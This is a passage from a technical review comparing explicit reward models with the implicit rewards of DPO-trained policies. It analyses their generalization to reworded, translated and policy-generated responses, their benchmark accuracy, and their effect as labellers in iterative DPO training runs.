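Suppose training takes one small step, of size $\eta$, on the pair $(x, y_w, y_l)$. To first order, the reward of some other response $y'$ to a prompt $x'$ changes by

$$\Delta r(x',y') \approx -\eta\,\big\langle \nabla r(x',y'),\, \nabla \ell(x,y_w,y_l)\big\rangle$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on the pair. The unseen response gains if the step moves the weights in a direction that also raises its own score. To get a readable formula, Razin and colleagues assume that training leaves the hidden representations fixed and changes only the last layer. In the explicit model, that layer is the weight vector $u$. In the implicit model, it is the unembedding matrix, which turns a hidden representation into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

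The explicit reward is $\langle u, h_{x,y}\rangle$, so its gradient with respect to $u$ is simply $h_{x,y}$, and the change becomes

$$\Delta r_{\mathrm{explicit}}(x',y') = \eta\,g\,\big\langle h_{x',y'},\; h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l}\big\rangle$$

Here $g = \sigma(r(x,y_l) - r(x,y_w))$ is a positive weight of the same form as the one in the DPO update. The unseen response's reward rises if its representation aligns better with that of the chosen response than with that of the rejected one, and the formula uses nothing else about the unseen response. If the representations encode meaning, the reward of a paraphrase of the chosen response should rise too, even if the two share no words.

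The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so the formula has to compare every token of the unseen response with every token of the training responses:

$$\Delta r_{\mathrm{implicit}}(x',y') \approx \eta\,g\,\beta^2\Big[\sum_{k,j}\rho_{k,j}(y_w)\,\big\langle h_{x',y'_{<k}},\,h_{x,y_{w,<j}}\big\rangle - \sum_{k,j}\rho_{k,j}(y_l)\,\big\langle h_{x',y'_{<k}},\,h_{x,y_{l,<j}}\big\rangle\Big]$$

Each inner product measures how similar two contexts are, where a context is the prompt plus the response up to that token. The explicit formula also uses similarity between representations, but here a coefficient multiplies it. For a training response $v$, the coefficient is

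$$\rho_{k,j}(v) = \mathbb{1}[y'_k = v_j] - \pi(y'_k\mid x,v_{<j}) - \pi(v_j\mid x',y'_{<k}) + \sum_{t}\pi(t\mid x',y'_{<k})\,\pi(t\mid x,v_{<j})$$

The first term is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The next two terms, which are subtracted, are the probabilities of each token appearing in the other's place. The last term measures how closely the two next-token distributions agree. When the tokens match, $\rho$ is positive, and similarity to the chosen response raises the reward. When they differ, the subtracted probabilities can outweigh the last term and make $\rho$ negative. This is most likely when each token would fit well in the other's place, as synonyms do.

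Suppose a prompt has five possible one-word answers, and training takes a step on a pair where "yes" beats "no". All the answers share one context, so the inner product is the same positive number for all of them, and each reward changes in proportion to the difference between the two coefficients.

| Answer | Probability before the step | $\rho$ for "yes" minus $\rho$ for "no" |
| --- | --- | --- |
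| yes | 40% | +0.70 |
| sure | 30% | −0.30 |
| maybe | 10% | −0.30 |
| never | 10% | −0.30 |
| no | 10% | −1.30 |

When a DPO step trains the model to prefer "yes" to "no", it raises the output layer's score for "yes" and lowers its score for "no". Rescaling the probabilities to sum to one then lowers the implicit reward for every other token by the same amount, so "sure" loses exactly as much as "never". An explicit reward model would raise the reward for "sure" and lower it for "never" if its representations place "sure" nearer to "yes".

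### A theorem about unseen tokens

Razin and colleagues turn this example into a theorem. They assume that:

- the hidden representations stay fixed during training;
- every training response is a single token;
- both kinds of model are able to rank all the training pairs correctly;
- gradient descent uses a small enough learning rate, and the reference model is the starting model.

Both models then fit the training pairs perfectly in the limit. On pairs of single-token responses that never appeared in training, the implicit reward has an accuracy of exactly 0.5, however long training lasts. The rows of the unembedding matrix for unseen tokens receive no gradient, so they never change. The log-ratios of the two responses therefore stay equal, and a tie counts as half correct.

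The explicit model's weight vector converges in direction to the max-margin separator, the direction that separates chosen from rejected representations by the widest margin. After enough training, the model correctly ranks every new pair that this separator ranks correctly. If the representations do not consistently separate good answers from bad ones, this result guarantees little about the model's accuracy on new pairs.

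The theorem's assumptions are restrictive. Real training also changes the representations, which adds terms that depend on the network's architecture and could help the implicit reward with unseen tokens. Real responses share most of their tokens with the training data. Razin and colleagues contrast their theorem with an earlier one by Im and Li, who proved under similar conditions that an implicit reward can generalize well to new prompts if the responses stay the same. Both results point to new responses as the problem, and iterative DPO produces them in every round.

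### Paraphrases, translations and other subjects

In the first test without frozen representations, Razin and colleagues used 120 prompts that ask whether a language model agrees with a statement. They wrote four chosen responses that agree, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four rejected ones that disagree, such as "My judgement: no". They trained explicit and implicit rewards on 80 of the prompts, starting from four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Both kinds ranked every original pair correctly, including those for the 40 held-out prompts. The researchers then reworded the responses, pairing, for example, "My response would be certainly" with "I lean toward nope". The explicit rewards still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit rewards ranked only about 2% correctly.

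That is far worse than guessing, so something the implicit reward learned must have carried over with the wrong sign. One possible cause is that both reworded agreements begin with "My", as do half of the rejected training responses and none of the chosen ones. Training would have made "My" a less likely opening, which would have lowered the implicit reward for the reworded agreements. The implicit reward still depends on tokens, as the theory predicts, but other paraphrases might have given a figure nearer 50%.

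For a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues used six instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained both kinds of reward on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat preferences, and separately on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of correct and incorrect solutions to math problems. Both kinds ranked over 99% of their training pairs correctly, so neither was undertrained. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the UltraFeedback test responses and translated them into French and Spanish. The researchers read 40 of the paraphrases and judged that 39 kept the original meaning.

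The table gives ranking accuracy, averaged over the six models and three training runs of each.

| Test set | Explicit, trained on chat | Implicit, trained on chat | Explicit, trained on maths | Implicit, trained on maths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UltraFeedback | 0.752 | 0.646 | 0.487 | 0.475 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 0.687 | 0.579 | 0.467 | 0.433 |
| UltraFeedback, French | 0.645 | 0.616 | 0.484 | 0.475 |
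| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 0.662 | 0.612 | 0.485 | 0.462 |
| RewardBench, maths | 0.513 | 0.737 | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| RewardMATH | 0.594 | 0.593 | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| RewardBench, code | 0.754 | 0.830 | 0.604 | 0.740 |

After training on chat data, the explicit reward was more accurate than the implicit reward on the ordinary UltraFeedback test set in all 18 comparisons. It was also more accurate on the paraphrased and translated versions, averaging 0.665 against 0.602. Razin and colleagues attribute both gaps to wording, since even ordinary test responses resemble the training responses in content but use different words.

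These averages are weaker evidence of sensitivity to wording than they first appear. The explicit reward dropped 8.7 percentage points from the original responses to the reworded ones, while the implicit reward dropped only 4.4. The explicit reward was better on both, but its lead shrank when the wording changed. Paraphrasing may also reduce real differences in quality, which would hurt any reward model's performance. Each test set has only 200 pairs, so the three-point gap on the French responses could be due to chance.

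On mathematics and code, the implicit reward trained on chat did better than the explicit one, averaging 0.720 against 0.621. The whole advantage comes from the two RewardBench sets, as the two rewards tied on RewardMATH. Razin and colleagues leave the reason for the advantage to future work.

The clearest evidence that surface features matter comes from the runs trained on mathematics. Both the explicit and implicit rewards ranked held-out RewardMATH pairs almost perfectly. On RewardBench's mathematics pairs, whose solutions are written in a different style, the explicit reward scored 0.988 and the implicit reward 0.515, barely better than guessing. The implicit reward scored 0.737 on the same pairs after training on chat, higher than after training on mathematics, so neither of its scores is likely to measure skill at judging mathematics. The explicit reward's 0.988 may also partly reflect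 something other than mathematical judgment, since it is higher than that reward's score on held-out RewardMATH pairs.

Training on mathematics did not help either kind of reward with chat. All eight scores on the UltraFeedback sets are below 0.5. Outside mathematics, the implicit reward averages slightly higher than the explicit reward, 0.517 against 0.505, entirely because of its scores on code.

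### Other differences between the two models

An implicit reward differs from an explicit one in two other ways that could explain the gap. It uses the representations of unfinished responses, which may mislead because they do not capture the full meaning, and it subtracts the reference model's log-probability. Razin and colleagues tested both possibilities with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and UltraFeedback. An explicit model that averaged the representations at every token behaved like the ordinary explicit model, and an implicit reward without a reference behaved like the ordinary implicit one. Changing the learning rate or $\beta$ did not alter the pattern either. Swamy and colleagues found that the reference lowers accuracy somewhat on forum summaries, but the implicit reward was still less accurate than the explicit model without it.

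A third kind of reward model helps identify the cause. It prompts the language model with the whole response and a question about whether the answer is correct, then uses the probability of the token "Yes" as the score. It has no separate linear layer, but the formula for its gradient step, like the explicit model's, depends on the response mainly through the response's representation. After training on chat data, its accuracy was 0.714 on ordinary UltraFeedback responses and 0.666 on the reworded ones, well above the implicit reward on both. On mathematics and code it averaged 0.616, close to the explicit model. The advantage over the implicit reward seems to come from reading the complete response before scoring it, rather than adding up the probabilities of its tokens, and a linear layer is only one way to do this.

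Razin and colleagues also measured how far apart each model places two responses, dividing by the standard deviation of its rewards to make the scales comparable. On the UltraFeedback test set, the average gap was 1.014 for the explicit reward and 0.813 for the implicit one, and the explicit gap was larger on every other test set. Earlier work by some of the same researchers proved that when a reward varies little between responses, reinforcement learning has a flatter objective and makes slower progress. But the usual DPO loop trains on hard labels, so the size of the gap would matter only if a developer used it to filter or weight the pairs. As Swamy and colleagues point out in a revised version of their paper, the variance of the reward therefore cannot explain their results.

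### Does the difficulty of generation explain the accuracy gap?

The generation–verification gap from the previous section might also explain the lower accuracy. An implicit reward might rank answers badly because its model has to learn to write good answers as well as to check them.

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones even if its policy rarely generates correct ones. They call a reward a verifier with margin $\delta$ if every correct response scores at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one. Multiplying the reference model's probability of each correct response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$ and rescaling gives a policy whose implicit reward separates correct from incorrect responses by exactly $\delta$. This increases the total probability of a correct answer by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$, which is about 148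 when $\delta/\beta = 5$. A model that found a correct answer once in a trillion attempts would then find one about once in seven billion, even though its implicit reward would rank every correct response above every incorrect one.

This is possible because the policy can differ from the reference model mostly near the end of the response. If the reference model would complete a partial answer correctly with probability $p$, the construction multiplies the probability of that partial answer by $1 + p\,(e^{\delta/\beta} - 1)$, before rescaling. On a hard problem, $p$ stays near zero until the answer is almost complete, so the new policy and the reference assign nearly the same probabilities to the early tokens. The new policy therefore has to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones as they finish, but it doesn't have to be much better than the reference at starting a correct answer.

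The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. Razin and colleagues tested whether training does so using Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every vertex of a graph exactly once and return to the start. A proposed cycle is easy to check, but no known efficient method finds one in every graph that has one. They trained 1-billion-parameter Pythia models on 1,000 graphs with ten vertices each. For each graph, the chosen response was an ordering of the vertices that forms a Hamiltonian cycle, and the rejected response was one that does not.

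On 200 new graphs, the explicit reward ranked 98.0% of pairs correctly and the implicit reward 99.3%. The policies that define the implicit rewards generated one answer for each training and test graph, and none of the answers was a valid cycle. Results were similar for graphs with eight or twelve vertices.

This refutes the general claim that an implicit reward can rank answers only as well as its policy can generate them, but not Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis about why training with an explicit reward produces better policies. The Hamiltonian test measured how accurately the rewards rank answers, not whether either would produce a better policy. Razin and colleagues grant that the difficulty of generation may still explain differences between trained policies.

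The two groups do disagree about accuracy. Swamy and colleagues also use their hypothesis to explain why implicit rewards rank held-out summaries less accurately, and the Hamiltonian test does not show whether that explanation is right. A model with some training writes good summaries fairly often, so $p$ is neither near zero nor near one for most of the response. To match the true reward, an implicit reward would have to track $p$ at every token, and Swamy and colleagues consider this lookahead hard to learn. The Hamiltonian test avoids this difficulty because $p$ stays near zero for so long. It also avoids the problem of wording, since every response is an ordering of the same ten numbers.

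Sensitivity to wording could also explain a result that Swamy and colleagues cite as support for their own hypothesis. Their explicit reward model lost its advantage when the true reward was ROUGE-L, the word-overlap score. Under that reward, two summaries with the same meaning can correctly receive different scores, so a reward that depends on exact tokens is at no disadvantage. A test to separate the two explanations would need long responses and a judge that ignores wording, and would vary only how hard good responses are to write.

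### Which kind of shift an iterative loop produces

Razin and colleagues did not measure accuracy across rounds of iterative DPO, so how their results apply to it depends on the kind of change the loop causes. A typical loop keeps the same sort of prompts but replaces the responses with new ones in the current policy's vocabulary, length and formatting. This is closer to rewording than to a change of subject, so it favours the explicit reward. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review, similarly says that scoring the model's own outputs with an explicit reward can reduce the mismatch between those outputs and the preference data.

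The formula for $\rho$ gives another reason for concern. When one policy generates several candidates for the same prompt, they are likely to contain tokens that would fit in each other's place, which tends to make $\rho$ negative. However, the implicit reward matched or beat the explicit one when the subject changed, as it would if a developer trained the first DPO policy on chat preferences and then ran the loop on mathematics or code prompts.

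The shift is smaller if the original pairs already came from the policy. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this case with mathematics and code problems whose answers a program can check. Gao and colleagues sampled five solutions per problem from a fine-tuned model, paired a correct one with an incorrect one, and trained several reward models on the pairs. In one test, each reward model picked the best of 4, 16 or 64 new solutions from the same fine-tuned model. In the other, it had to locate the first error in differently formatted solutions from the ProcessBench benchmark. The table compares Q-RM, an explicit reward model, with the implicit reward from DPO and a new implicit reward that Gao and colleagues propose. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of picked solutions that were correct, and the last three give an F1 score, a combined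 measure of missed errors and false alarms.

| Starting model | Picking: explicit | Picking: DPO | Picking: new implicit | Locating errors: explicit | Locating errors: DPO | Locating errors: new implicit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.1 | 26.3 | 28.1 | 38.2 | 27.8 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.3 | 46.7 | 46.8 | 45.3 | 42.4 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.3 | 7.7 | 8.6 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
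| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.7 | 19.9 | 20.7 | 37.7 | 31.9 | 38.3 |

Picking among fresh samples is close to what a labeller does in the first round of a loop, and on that task the DPO reward stayed within a point of the explicit reward. When the format changed, the DPO reward fell behind on three of the four models. The task may explain some of that drop, because locating an error requires a score for each step and DPO trains only the total for the whole response.

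The near-tie may also be specific to mathematics, where Razin and colleagues likewise found no gap on familiar data. Their chat models showed a gap of more than ten points even without a deliberate shift, and chat is closer to the open-ended tasks for which developers need a learned labeller. The implicit reward also scored lower on *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark that tests reward models on diverse preferences. Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO's implicit reward averaged 55.4, against 64.7 for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an explicit model of the same size. The two models were trained on different data, so the form of the reward may account for only part of the difference.

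Gao and colleagues' new reward is still a log-ratio, and they reject the idea that this form is unsuitable in itself. They train the model so that the average log-ratio up to each token predicts whether the finished solution will be correct. After this training, the implicit reward was slightly better than the explicit one at locating errors on three models and much better on the fourth. A log-ratio can therefore be more robust to a change of format if training constrains its value throughout the response.

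Ordinary DPO does not impose that constraint, so a developer would have to train the improved reward as a separate model. This would lose the implicit reward's main advantage, which is that the policy already provides it. The method also learns from solutions that a program has marked right or wrong, and Gao and colleagues did not test it on preferences about open-ended answers.

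## Accuracy of the two reward types on unseen preference data

Lin and colleagues support their case for an explicit reward model with accuracy tests. They trained both types of reward on the same preference pairs, then tested them on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on pairs from other sources. Their training sets were at least ten times as large as those Razin and colleagues used to study wording. Some tests by other researchers also favor the explicit reward, but others favor the implicit one, which was seven points more accurate in one test.

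### Six datasets and three base models

Lin and colleagues trained instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B on HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena or UltraFeedback. They tested each trained model on held-out pairs from its training dataset and on the five other datasets, with three training runs per combination.

| Dataset | Content | Pairs | Labels from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | Conversations with Anthropic's Claude | 115,000 | People |
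| Chatbot Arena | Conversations with two competing chatbots | 22,000 | People |
| UltraFeedback | General instructions | 340,000 | GPT-4 |
| Nectar | General instructions | 365,000 | GPT-4 |
| Summarisation | Summaries of forum posts | 92,000 | People |
| WebGPT | Answers to "Explain Like I'm Five" questions | 13,000 | People |

The next table gives ranking accuracy in percent, averaged over the three base models.

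| Trained on | Same dataset: explicit | Same dataset: implicit | Other datasets: explicit | Other datasets: implicit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena | 77.7 | 79.0 | 64.0 | 62.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 71.6 | 72.3 | 66.8 | 63.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 80.5 | 78.8 | 67.9 | 65.4 |

On familiar data, the two rewards had nearly the same average accuracy, 76.6% for the explicit reward and 76.7% for the implicit one, and the explicit reward was more accurate in 52% of the comparisons. On the other datasets, the averages were 66.3% and 63.5%, and the explicit reward was more accurate in over 90% of the comparisons. Across all their tests with shifted data, Lin and colleagues found that the implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit one by 3 points on average and 7 at most. Both rewards lost more than ten points when the dataset changed, so most of the drop was unrelated to the form of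 the reward.

The explicit reward's lead is less consistent on individual test sets. For Gemma-2B, the only model with separate figures for each dataset, the explicit reward was more accurate in 11 of 15 comparisons. The implicit reward was about one point better on UltraFeedback and Nectar after training on Chatbot Arena, but about five points worse on Nectar after training on HH-RLHF. The explicit reward's average lead across the 15 comparisons was 2.1 points, compared with 3.7 in the summary results for the same model. The detailed figures may come from fewer training runs.

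The two rewards also had different training settings. The explicit model trained for one epoch (one pass over the data) at a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁶, and the DPO model for two epochs at 1×10⁻⁶ with $\beta = 0.03$. Lin and colleagues searched for the settings that gave the Gemma models the best accuracy on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, then used those settings for every dataset. Tuning each reward separately is fairer than forcing one setting on both, since a learning rate that suits one loss may not suit the other. But they measured accuracy only on familiar data during the search, so a second epoch might have helped the implicit reward on that data and hurt it on unfamiliar data.

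The choice of settings made little difference in the search. For Gemma-7B, accuracy ranged from 80.0% to 81.4% for the explicit reward and from 78.1% to 80.5% for the implicit one. Razin and colleagues also found that the explicit reward stayed ahead on reworded responses when they changed the learning rate or $\beta$. The settings are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, though the gap is small enough that they could explain part of it.

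### New prompts and new responses, separately

Switching from UltraFeedback to WebGPT changes the prompts, responses and judges at once. Lin and colleagues ran two further tests with Gemma-2B to separate the effect of the prompts from that of the responses.

The test on new prompts used summaries of Reddit posts for training and summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles for testing, both labelled by the same annotators. The test on new responses kept UltraFeedback's prompts but used new answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from a Llama 3 model that had already been through iterative DPO. GPT-4 labelled these new pairs using UltraFeedback's original procedure. The explicit reward was more accurate in both tests.

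The test with new responses resembles an iterative loop more closely, but its implicit reward came from a Gemma model and judged text written by Llama models. In a self-labelling loop, the policy's implicit reward judges the policy's own text.

### DPO-trained models on public benchmarks

Benchmarks cover many more models, but they rarely hold the training data constant. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) has 2,985 pairs in four sections: ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. A fifth section, counted at half weight, combines test sets from older preference datasets.

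DPO-trained models did well at first, taking three of the top five places in the Allen Institute for AI's *RewardBench* announcement. In Lambert and colleagues' later standings, the seven best open models were all reward models built to score or compare responses, led by ArmoRM-Llama3-8B at 89.0. The best DPO-trained model, StableLM 2 12B Chat, came eighth with 77.4.

The gap was widest on the older test sets, where the seven leaders scored between 71% and 75% and the DPO-trained models in the top twenty scored between 48% and 56%, close to guessing. Some explicit models had an advantage because their developers had trained them on other parts of the same datasets. Lambert and colleagues point out that the Starling reward models did well without this advantage, and they leave the gap unexplained.

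Missing information also lowers the scores of DPO-trained models on a public leaderboard. Computing the implicit reward requires the exact reference model, which developers do not always identify. When Lambert and colleagues left out the reference for 14 DPO-trained models, average scores fell by 4.5 to 18 points. Using a similar but wrong reference reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing. Removing the reference raised the scores of three Qwen chat models on ordinary chat by 25 to 36 points, which suggests that the testers had paired them with the wrong reference. A developer running iterative DPO knows the reference, so this part of the gap would not arise.

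Implicit DPO rewards no longer appear among the leading models in a newer benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced most of the earlier prompts with unpublished ones from real users and tests whether a reward model can pick the one correct response among four. Its published table of 21 leading models includes only explicit reward models and prompted language models. The top scorer, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, is an explicit model with 84.1, ahead of much larger systems such as Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5. The absence of DPO rewards may equally mean that developers stopped entering them or that they would score badly. The leading explicit models also differ from the old DPO chat models in their base models and preference data, so the table cannot isolate the effect of using an explicit rather than an implicit reward.

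Results from matched comparisons are less uniform. Lin and colleagues tested their Gemma-2B rewards on the first RewardBench. The explicit reward averaged higher than the implicit one after training on HH-RLHF (68.5 to 61.6) and UltraFeedback (69.4 to 63.8). But after training on Chatbot Arena, the implicit reward averaged higher (60.1 to 56.3), largely because it led 73.6 to 62.0 on reasoning.

The UltraFeedback result on reasoning conflicts with earlier evidence. Razin and colleagues found that an implicit reward trained on UltraFeedback was better at judging mathematics and code, while Lin and colleagues found the explicit reward more accurate on reasoning, 83.0 to 71.7. Training set size may explain the difference. The implicit reward was more accurate on reasoning when trained on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs or 22,000 Chatbot Arena pairs, and less accurate when trained on the two much larger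 datasets. This is only a guess, since the base models and training settings also differ between the studies.

The implicit reward has a clearer advantage on *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built around small errors. GPT-4o wrote most of the correct and incorrect responses, so a reward model could not succeed by recognizing the stronger writer. In one example, the wrong answer about Schrödinger's cat differs from the correct one only in replacing "superposition" with "entanglement". The benchmark also varies length and formatting, so the wrong answer is sometimes longer or better formatted. The table gives accuracy in percent for explicit models and DPO models from the 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2.5 series, trained on the same four datasets.

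| Trained on | Explicit | Implicit | DPO policy's log-probability, no reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 60.1 | 62.1 | 54.4 |
| StackExchange | 56.9 | 59.9 | 53.6 |
| Nectar | 54.1 | 58.8 | 44.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 52.2 | 57.5 | 47.8 |

The implicit reward is more accurate in every row, by 3.8 points on average. On the same benchmark's general leaderboard, where training data vary, an explicit Skywork model led with 70.1, and the DPO-trained Tulu-2-DPO-13B scored 63.8. Explicit models can therefore rank higher on a leaderboard even when the implicit reward is more accurate on equal data.

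Liu and colleagues attribute the implicit reward's higher accuracy to the reference model, because accuracy drops sharply without it. The drop shows that the implicit reward needs the reference model, but it doesn't explain why the implicit reward is more accurate than an explicit reward model. Without the reference model, the reward is just the log-probability of the answer, which penalizes long answers because every token adds a negative number.

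*RMGAP* reports a comparison with the opposite result. Each test item has a prompt and four responses in different styles, such as a terse legal definition and a chatty explanation for teenagers, and the prompt is written so that only one response fits. With both models built on Tulu 3 8B, the explicit reward model ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly, compared with 55.4% for the DPO model's implicit reward. They picked the best of all four responses 39.3% and 31.1% of the time, respectively, compared with 25% for guessing.

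### Judging the policy's own responses

As part of their work on DICE, their self-labelling pipeline, Chen and colleagues had a DPO policy judge responses it had just written, which none of the tests above did. The policy was Zephyr-7B-beta, which its developers made by training a fine-tuned Mistral model with DPO on about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. For comparison, Chen and colleagues trained an explicit reward model from the same fine-tuned model on the same pairs. They also included a public explicit model based on Llama 3 8B and trained on 555,000 pairs.

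GPT-4o labelled 500 pairs of responses that the policy had written. The implicit reward agreed with 69.8% of its labels, the explicit model trained on the same data with 62.4%, and the model trained on 555,000 pairs with 65.6%.

With 500 pairs, chance matters. If the scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference between the implicit reward and the same-data explicit model is

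$$\sqrt{\frac{0.698 \times 0.302}{500} + \frac{0.624 \times 0.376}{500}} \approx 0.030$$

The gap of 0.074 is therefore about 2.5 standard errors. If the two models were equally accurate, a gap at least that large would appear in roughly one test in 75. The gap of 0.042 to the larger explicit model is about 1.4 standard errors, and equally accurate models would show a gap at least that large in about one test in six.

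However, all three models judged the same pairs, so their scores are not independent. The precision of each comparison depends on how many pairs only one of the two models got right. If the scores were independent, the implicit reward and the same-data model would differ in this way on about 225 pairs. If they differed on only 150, the gap between them would be about 3 standard errors, and the gap to the larger model would be about 1.7 under the same assumption. The implicit reward's advantage over the same-data model therefore looks real for these particular models, but its advantage over the larger model remains uncertain.

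These calculations account only for chance in which pairs were sampled. Results also vary between training runs, and Chen and colleagues tested only one trained model of each kind. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the standard deviation between runs reached 3.7 points on familiar data and 3.1 points on unfamiliar data.

The choice of pairs is a bigger problem. Chen and colleagues drew them from the preference dataset that their loop built in its first round. For each prompt, the loop had sampled 16 responses and kept the two with the highest and lowest length-penalized implicit reward. The test therefore used pairs with a large difference in implicit reward, which gave the implicit reward an advantage over the explicit models.

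A simple model shows how large this effect could be. Suppose two rewards are equally accurate, and each equals a response's true quality plus independent, normally distributed error. Pairs are formed from the responses that one reward scores highest and lowest out of 16, and the errors are large enough that this reward orders 70% of the pairs correctly. The other reward would then order only about 57% of them correctly. On randomly drawn pairs, both would order about 57% correctly. In practice the rewards share training data and probably make some of the same errors, so the effect should be smaller, but it could still account for much or all of a seven-point gap.

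A fair version of the test would draw the pairs at random, or use each reward to pick the best and worst responses and then compare the picks. Gao and colleagues used a test close to the second kind and found a near-tie on mathematics and code. Chen and colleagues argue only that the implicit reward is competitive for judging its own policy's output, and they grant that explicit models do better across a wider range of tasks when preference data are abundant.

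### Why the results differ

The table shows the implicit reward's accuracy minus the explicit reward's, for comparisons that share at least a base model.

| Test | Who wrote the responses | What decides the label | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lin and colleagues, other datasets | Various models and people | People or GPT-4 | −2.8 |
| Liu and colleagues | Mostly GPT-4o | Correctness or safety | +3.8 |
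| *RMGAP*, Tulu 3 8B | Seven leading models | Fit with the prompt's style | −7.3 |
| Chen and colleagues | The policy itself | GPT-4o | +7.4 |

The two studies use "out of distribution" differently. Lin and colleagues apply it to any dataset other than the training set, but some of these are closer to the training data than others. Nectar, for example, takes some of its prompts from UltraFeedback. Chen and colleagues took their prompts from the data both rewards had trained on, so only the responses were new. Lin and colleagues would classify this as a response shift, which should favour the explicit reward.

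Besides the selection of pairs, which model wrote the text may explain why it did not. When another model wrote it, some tokens can have very small values for both probabilities in the implicit reward's log-ratio. A slight change in either probability can then greatly change the ratio and add noise to the score. A policy's own samples contain fewer such tokens. This would make the implicit reward more reliable on its own policy's text than on text by Llama or GPT-4o, but none of these studies tests the explanation directly.

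Accuracy also depends on who labelled the data. In Lin and colleagues' Gemma-2B results, both kinds of reward were about 71% accurate on HH-RLHF after training on it, but only 57% to 58% accurate after training on UltraFeedback. Some of that drop probably reflects disagreement between GPT-4, which labelled UltraFeedback, and the people who labelled HH-RLHF, rather than a failure to recognize quality. People also disagree among themselves, and Lambert and colleagues say this limits accuracy on some older human-labelled sets to between 60% and 70%. In Chen and colleagues' test, the labelling standard hardly changed between training and testing, because GPT-4 labelled the training data and GPT-4o labelled the test data.

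Sensitivity to exact words may even help when the label depends on an objective error. If two responses differ in one false term, the implicit reward compares them token by token, while an explicit model has to keep the difference in a single summary of each response. This fits the results of Liu and colleagues and the code section of RewardBench, where Lambert and colleagues note that correct and incorrect programs often differ by one or two tokens. This sensitivity doesn't explain why the explicit reward was more accurate on reasoning after training on UltraFeedback.

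For a developer running iterative DPO on open-ended chat, the two most relevant tests have opposite weaknesses. Lin and colleagues repeated their runs and used many datasets, but their new responses came from other models. Chen and colleagues used the policy's own responses, but they tested one model of each kind, on pairs that the implicit reward had chosen. The better-established result is that explicit rewards are modestly more accurate than implicit ones on unfamiliar data. It is still unclear whether this holds when the unfamiliar responses come from the policy itself.

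### From accuracy to usefulness as a labeller

A reward model's accuracy on a benchmark is a good guide to how well it picks the best of several responses, which is half of a labeller's job. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers by the same language model, on tasks such as mathematics, coding and instruction following. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked.

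The link is much weaker once a policy trains on the reward. Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models in PPO training, starting from a Tulu 3 model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with accuracies from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced policies of similar quality, near the 60.3 that ordinary DPO achieved with the same preference data.

It mattered more whether the reward model and policy had started from the same fine-tuned model. When they hadn't, performance after PPO fell sharply, even if the reward model was near the top of the benchmark. A mismatch between the prompts used to train the two also lowered performance. An implicit reward obtained from the policy always shares its starting model, while an explicit one does so only if the developer starts both from the same model, as Lin and colleagues did. Since iterative DPO uses only the ranking of the responses,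 it isn't clear how far these PPO results apply to it.

Other attempts to predict training results from accuracy have also had mixed success. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the best reward models, a higher RewardBench score went with worse results after RLHF. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models with the policies trained on them and found a correlation of 0.55 for their own benchmark and 0.21 for RewardBench. Neither correlation was statistically significant at the 5% level.

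A three-point lead in accuracy is therefore too small to show which labeller produces the better policy. Lin and colleagues did get a better policy with the explicit labeller in a small iterative run. Zhang and colleagues ran both ranking tests and training runs.

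## Training runs that compare the two ways of labelling

In iterative DPO, the labels affect what the policy learns, which in turn shapes the responses to be labelled next. An accuracy test on fixed pairs doesn't capture this feedback, so the better comparison is to train two policies that differ only in which labeller they use. Lin and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both did this, and both got the better policy with labels from an explicit reward model. *D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) found that keeping the labeller separate from the policy mattered more than the form of the labeller's reward.

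### One loop, two labellers

Lin and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback twice, once with DPO and once as an explicit reward model. Both versions of the loop started from the DPO policy and ran for two rounds, with eight responses per prompt. The prompts came from a collection that Dong and colleagues had released, so both the prompts and the responses were new to the labelling models. The table shows the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, in percent.

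| Labeller | Before DPO | After DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit | 5.88 | 10.09 | 13.56 | 13.86 |
| Implicit | 5.88 | 10.09 | 11.02 | 11.13 |

Explicit labels added 3.8 points to the DPO policy's win rate, and implicit labels added 1.0. About 90% of each gain came in the first round.

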